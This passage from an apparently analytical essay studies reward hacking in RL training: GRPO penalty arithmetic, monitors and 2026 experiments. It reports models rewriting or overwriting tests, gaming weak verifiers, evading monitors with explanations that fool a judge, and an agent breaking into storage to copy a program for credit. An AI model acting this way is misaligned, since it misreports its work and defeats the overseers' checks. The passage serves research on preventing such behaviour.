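The timing of the reward for reporting may matter too. In some of Hochberg's simulations, a single network learned from solvable and unsolvable tasks together. When the reward was introduced at the same time as the penalty, the network often concealed its cheating instead of reporting, apparently because training on solvable tasks had taught it not to report. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this in nearly all runs. According to Hochberg, OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by expanding graders that reward models for identifying a broken task,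 asking for clarification or stopping safely. How well this works in large models is still unknown.

### Attempts scored against one another

The calculation so far compares average rewards, but many training programs first rescale the rewards. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the program scores each attempt against the others. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the formula as

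$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Training makes an attempt with a positive score more likely and one with a negative score less likely.

Suppose seven of eight attempts fail honestly and earn 0, while the eighth takes a shortcut and earns *x* after its penalty. The mean is *x*/8 and the standard deviation is √7*x*/8. The shortcut's score is its distance above the mean, 7*x*/8, divided by the standard deviation. This equals √7, or about 2.65, for any positive *x*.

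| Rewards in a group of eight attempts | Shortcut's score | Honest pass's score |
|---|---|---|
| Seven honest failures, shortcut keeps 1 | 2.65 | – |
| Seven honest failures, shortcut keeps 0.1 | 2.65 | – |
| Seven honest failures, shortcut ends at −0.1 | −2.65 | – |
| Six honest failures, one honest pass, shortcut keeps 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Six honest failures, one honest pass, shortcut keeps 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.33 |

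A penalty of 0.9 therefore has no effect in a group without an honest pass, while a penalty of 1.1 reverses the score. If the group has even one honest pass, smaller penalties also have an effect, because training can then favour that pass over the shortcut. Harder tasks produce fewer groups with an honest pass, so a small penalty has less effect on them.

Rescaling also limits the effect of large penalties. If the only shortcut in a group is caught, it scores −2.65 whether its reward before rescaling was −0.1 or −100. With the earlier numbers, 63 percent of shortcuts pass uncaught and score 2.65, 30 percent are caught and score −2.65, and the remaining 7 percent fail unnoticed and have no effect. The average score is about 0.9, so training still encourages the shortcut. On this calculation, a penalty of 3 no longer deters the shortcut on impossible tasks, and neither would a penalty of 300.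 The size of the penalty matters again once shortcuts are common enough that the same group contains both caught and uncaught ones.

These results depend on dividing by the standard deviation. Some versions, such as the one in *MDP-GRPO* (2026), add a small constant to the divisor, which lowers the score only when the remaining reward is tiny. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, so its scores stay proportional to differences in reward (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). A penalty of 0.9 would then cut the lone shortcut's score from 0.875 to 0.0875, which would slow the learning of the shortcut but not reverse it.

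Girgis and colleagues keep the division but rescale the reward and the rule violations separately before combining them, so the weight on the violations always affects the score. If that weight were half the weight on the reward, a lone shortcut that was caught would score half what it would without a penalty.

### Why a baseline is not loss framing

The mean that GRPO subtracts looks like a reference point. An attempt that earns 0 gets a negative score if the group's average is 0.5. But the score rises in a straight line with reward and, unlike the value function in prospect theory, gives no extra weight to results below the mean.

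Adding the same amount to every reward still makes no difference, because the mean changes by that amount too. The baseline mainly makes the updates less erratic, by separating a good attempt at a hard task from an ordinary attempt at an easy one. It does not change which behaviour training favours on average. The program calculates the score after the attempt, so the agent never faces a choice described as a loss.

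### Training on harder and easier tasks

In training experiments, models turn to shortcuts sooner when honest success is scarce. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the rewritten tests too. After about ten training steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. After about 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time using print statements that could not fail.

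Of the two models, Phi-4-mini kept solving the easier problems honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which still had a lower success rate, returned to cheating.

Easier problems may differ in other ways, so Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10 out of 256 attempts, both models returned to cheating sooner. The problems were just as hard, and the models received no message about failing. This is good evidence that a lack of rewarded honest work is enough to cause cheating, without anything like frustration.

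Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, which could also replace the test function. The model learned to cheat in all ten training runs on a set where it initially solved 20 percent of the problems, but in only six of ten on a set where it initially solved 49 percent. Cheating also became dominant about 70 steps later on the easier set. Doubling the length of training on that set made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some cheating as well as delaying it.

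Failure leads to shortcuts only if the scoring program rewards them. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car". A weak checker also accepted a bare list of the eastbound trains. The researchers trained one copy of a model with this checker and another, in otherwise the same way, with a stricter checker that renamed the trains before testing the rule. Only the copy trained with the weak checker learned to submit lists. After about 500 steps, its score from that checker was roughly 3.5 points higher, on a 10-point scale, than its answers deserved.

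The existing models the researchers tested took about 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the difficulty levels and about 460 in the harder half. But GPT-4o, which solved 1 percent of the hardest tasks, took no shortcuts, while GPT-5 nano solved 3 percent and took shortcuts on 184 of 250. The researchers presume that GPT-5 nano's training rewarded answers that passed automatic checks and that GPT-4o's did not. Such training doesn't always produce shortcuts. Olmo-3 32B had this training and took no shortcuts, though Olmo-3.1, a version trained this way for longer, took 13.

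Shortcuts can also reinforce themselves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that as shortcuts make up more of the passing attempts, they have more influence on the next update. This can help them grow further even while the average reward rises. The paper also proves that when the checker rewards shortcuts and honest passes equally, the problem cannot be detected from the training record alone. Detecting it requires checking at least some of the passing answers in another way.

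Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one OpenAI training run increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received credit for completing the task.

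### Training with larger penalties

A penalty no larger than the reward can work if the monitor catches every instance of cheating. In *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 study, Wong, Engels and Nanda used a monitor with access to the right answer and subtracted the full reward for a correct solution whenever the model cheated. Cheating after training fell from 79 percent to about zero. The monitor caught every shortcut, so cheating never earned more than an honest failure.

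Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested several penalties with imperfect monitors. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in groups of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. The instructions allowed shortcuts, so the experiment tests how penalties work, not whether a model will break a rule. One monitor read the model's activations while the model wrote the program. For the other, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether it had responded truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes" themselves, and read the activations at that point.

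| Largest possible penalty | Cheating among passing solutions, first monitor | Cheating among passing solutions, second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% |

Jiang and colleagues point out that a penalty of up to 1 cannot push the reward for a passing shortcut below the reward for an honest failure. With the first monitor, a penalty of 0.5 did almost nothing and a penalty of 10 nearly ended the cheating, which fits the GRPO calculation well. The second monitor's 53 percent does not fit the claim that small penalties change nothing. Groups that included an honest pass could explain some of the reduction, but not the difference between the monitors.

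Some of the training problems in this comparison had wrong tests that only a shortcut could pass. The large penalty worked despite these problems, as expected with a monitor that catches nearly everything. But the figures come from new problems with correct tests, so they do not show how often the model still cheated on the training problems with wrong tests.

Wu and Tang found a similar threshold. They reduced the reward for attempts whose activations suggested a shortcut, and did so before GRPO rescaled the rewards so that the rescaling would not undo the reduction. Phi-4-mini still cheated 84 percent of the time at one penalty setting, but only 25 percent at a higher one. Their formula implies that the lower setting removes between half and all of a suspicious attempt's reward, while the higher one removes more than all of it. A further increase made little difference. The example of the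 lone shortcut would predict this pattern, although Wu and Tang do not explain it that way.

Wong and colleagues compare the average rewards for cheating and honest work in their experiment. A correct program earned 3 points, and one that only compiled earned 0.5. With an artificial monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, cheating earned 0.8 points on average, while honest work earned about 1.25 when the model solved 35 percent of the problems. By the same arithmetic, cheating and honest work would earn the same at a success rate of about 20 percent, which is where the model started on this set of problems.

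The realistic monitors did worse because the model learned to evade them. When one model was trained against another language model that judged its answers, the share of cheating answers that included an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, and these explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating. Jiang and colleagues saw a larger failure with a simple monitor based on word frequencies. By step 240, the monitor missed almost all the shortcuts, and cheating had returned to 46 percent of the passing solutions in training. The detection rate in the inequality can therefore fall during training, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may become too small.

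Heavier penalties are also only a partial solution. Wong and colleagues found that they suppressed more cheating. But with the heaviest penalty, which also increased with the monitor's suspicion, 40 percent of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. These models had learned to satisfy the monitor instead of solving the problems.

### Penalties that adapt during training

If the necessary penalty changes, a training program could adjust the penalty during training. Girgis and colleagues set a limit on how often a model may break a rule, such as 1 percent of the time. The penalty's weight rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. In a simple grid game, a driving simulation and mathematical problems, their method kept to such limits better than alternatives did.

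This avoids having to guess *p*, *q* and *d* in advance. If hard tasks make shortcuts more attractive, violations increase and so does the weight. But the program can respond only to violations it detects. If a model learned to hide its shortcuts, the weight would fall just when the inequality requires a larger penalty. The limit is also an average over many tasks, so an agent that behaved well on the easy ones could satisfy it and still cheat on most of the impossible ones, if those were rare.

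*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes which behaviours it penalizes during training. A language model periodically reads recent answers, looks for bad habits that the scoring model seems to reward, and writes new penalties for them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training before quality declined. The method could help with newly invented shortcuts, but the tasks had no tests to pass, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when honest success is impossible.

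### From training to use

A deployed model normally receives no reward for its task, and the agents that cheated in 65 to 100 percent of Ozer and Nti's episodes received none for cheating. The inequality can explain such cheating only if training produced a habit that carries over to new tasks.

Some cheating habits do carry over to new settings. The 79 percent cheating rate in *Steering RL Training* was measured after training, in a test that varied the name of the function the model had to overwrite, so the model had learned more than one particular trick. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat in one environment also cheated on other programming benchmarks, but that the rates were lower on the harder of these benchmarks, at 10 to 14 percent of passing solutions for the models that cheated most. It suggests that shortcuts are harder to carry out on difficult problems.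 In the inequality, *q* can fall along with *p*, so a harder task does not always make cheating more attractive.

Other evidence suggests that models have learned to cheat mainly when honest work looks hopeless. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more as games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi became harder. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents discussed tasks on a shared message board. Hochberg notes that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Unclear instructions or repeated failure could also produce this pattern, so neither result shows that rewards in training caused it.

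A model can learn to cheat only on hopeless tasks if it can recognize them. Otherwise, training on a mixture of tasks will teach it a single habit, which may be cheating or honesty depending on how many tasks are unsolvable. To test this, researchers could train copies of a model with different penalties and different rewards for honest failure, then give each copy new tasks of known difficulty without rewarding it. If the inequality explains what deployed agents do, the copies should begin to cheat at different levels of difficulty, and those that earned enough for honest failure should report the impossible tasks.
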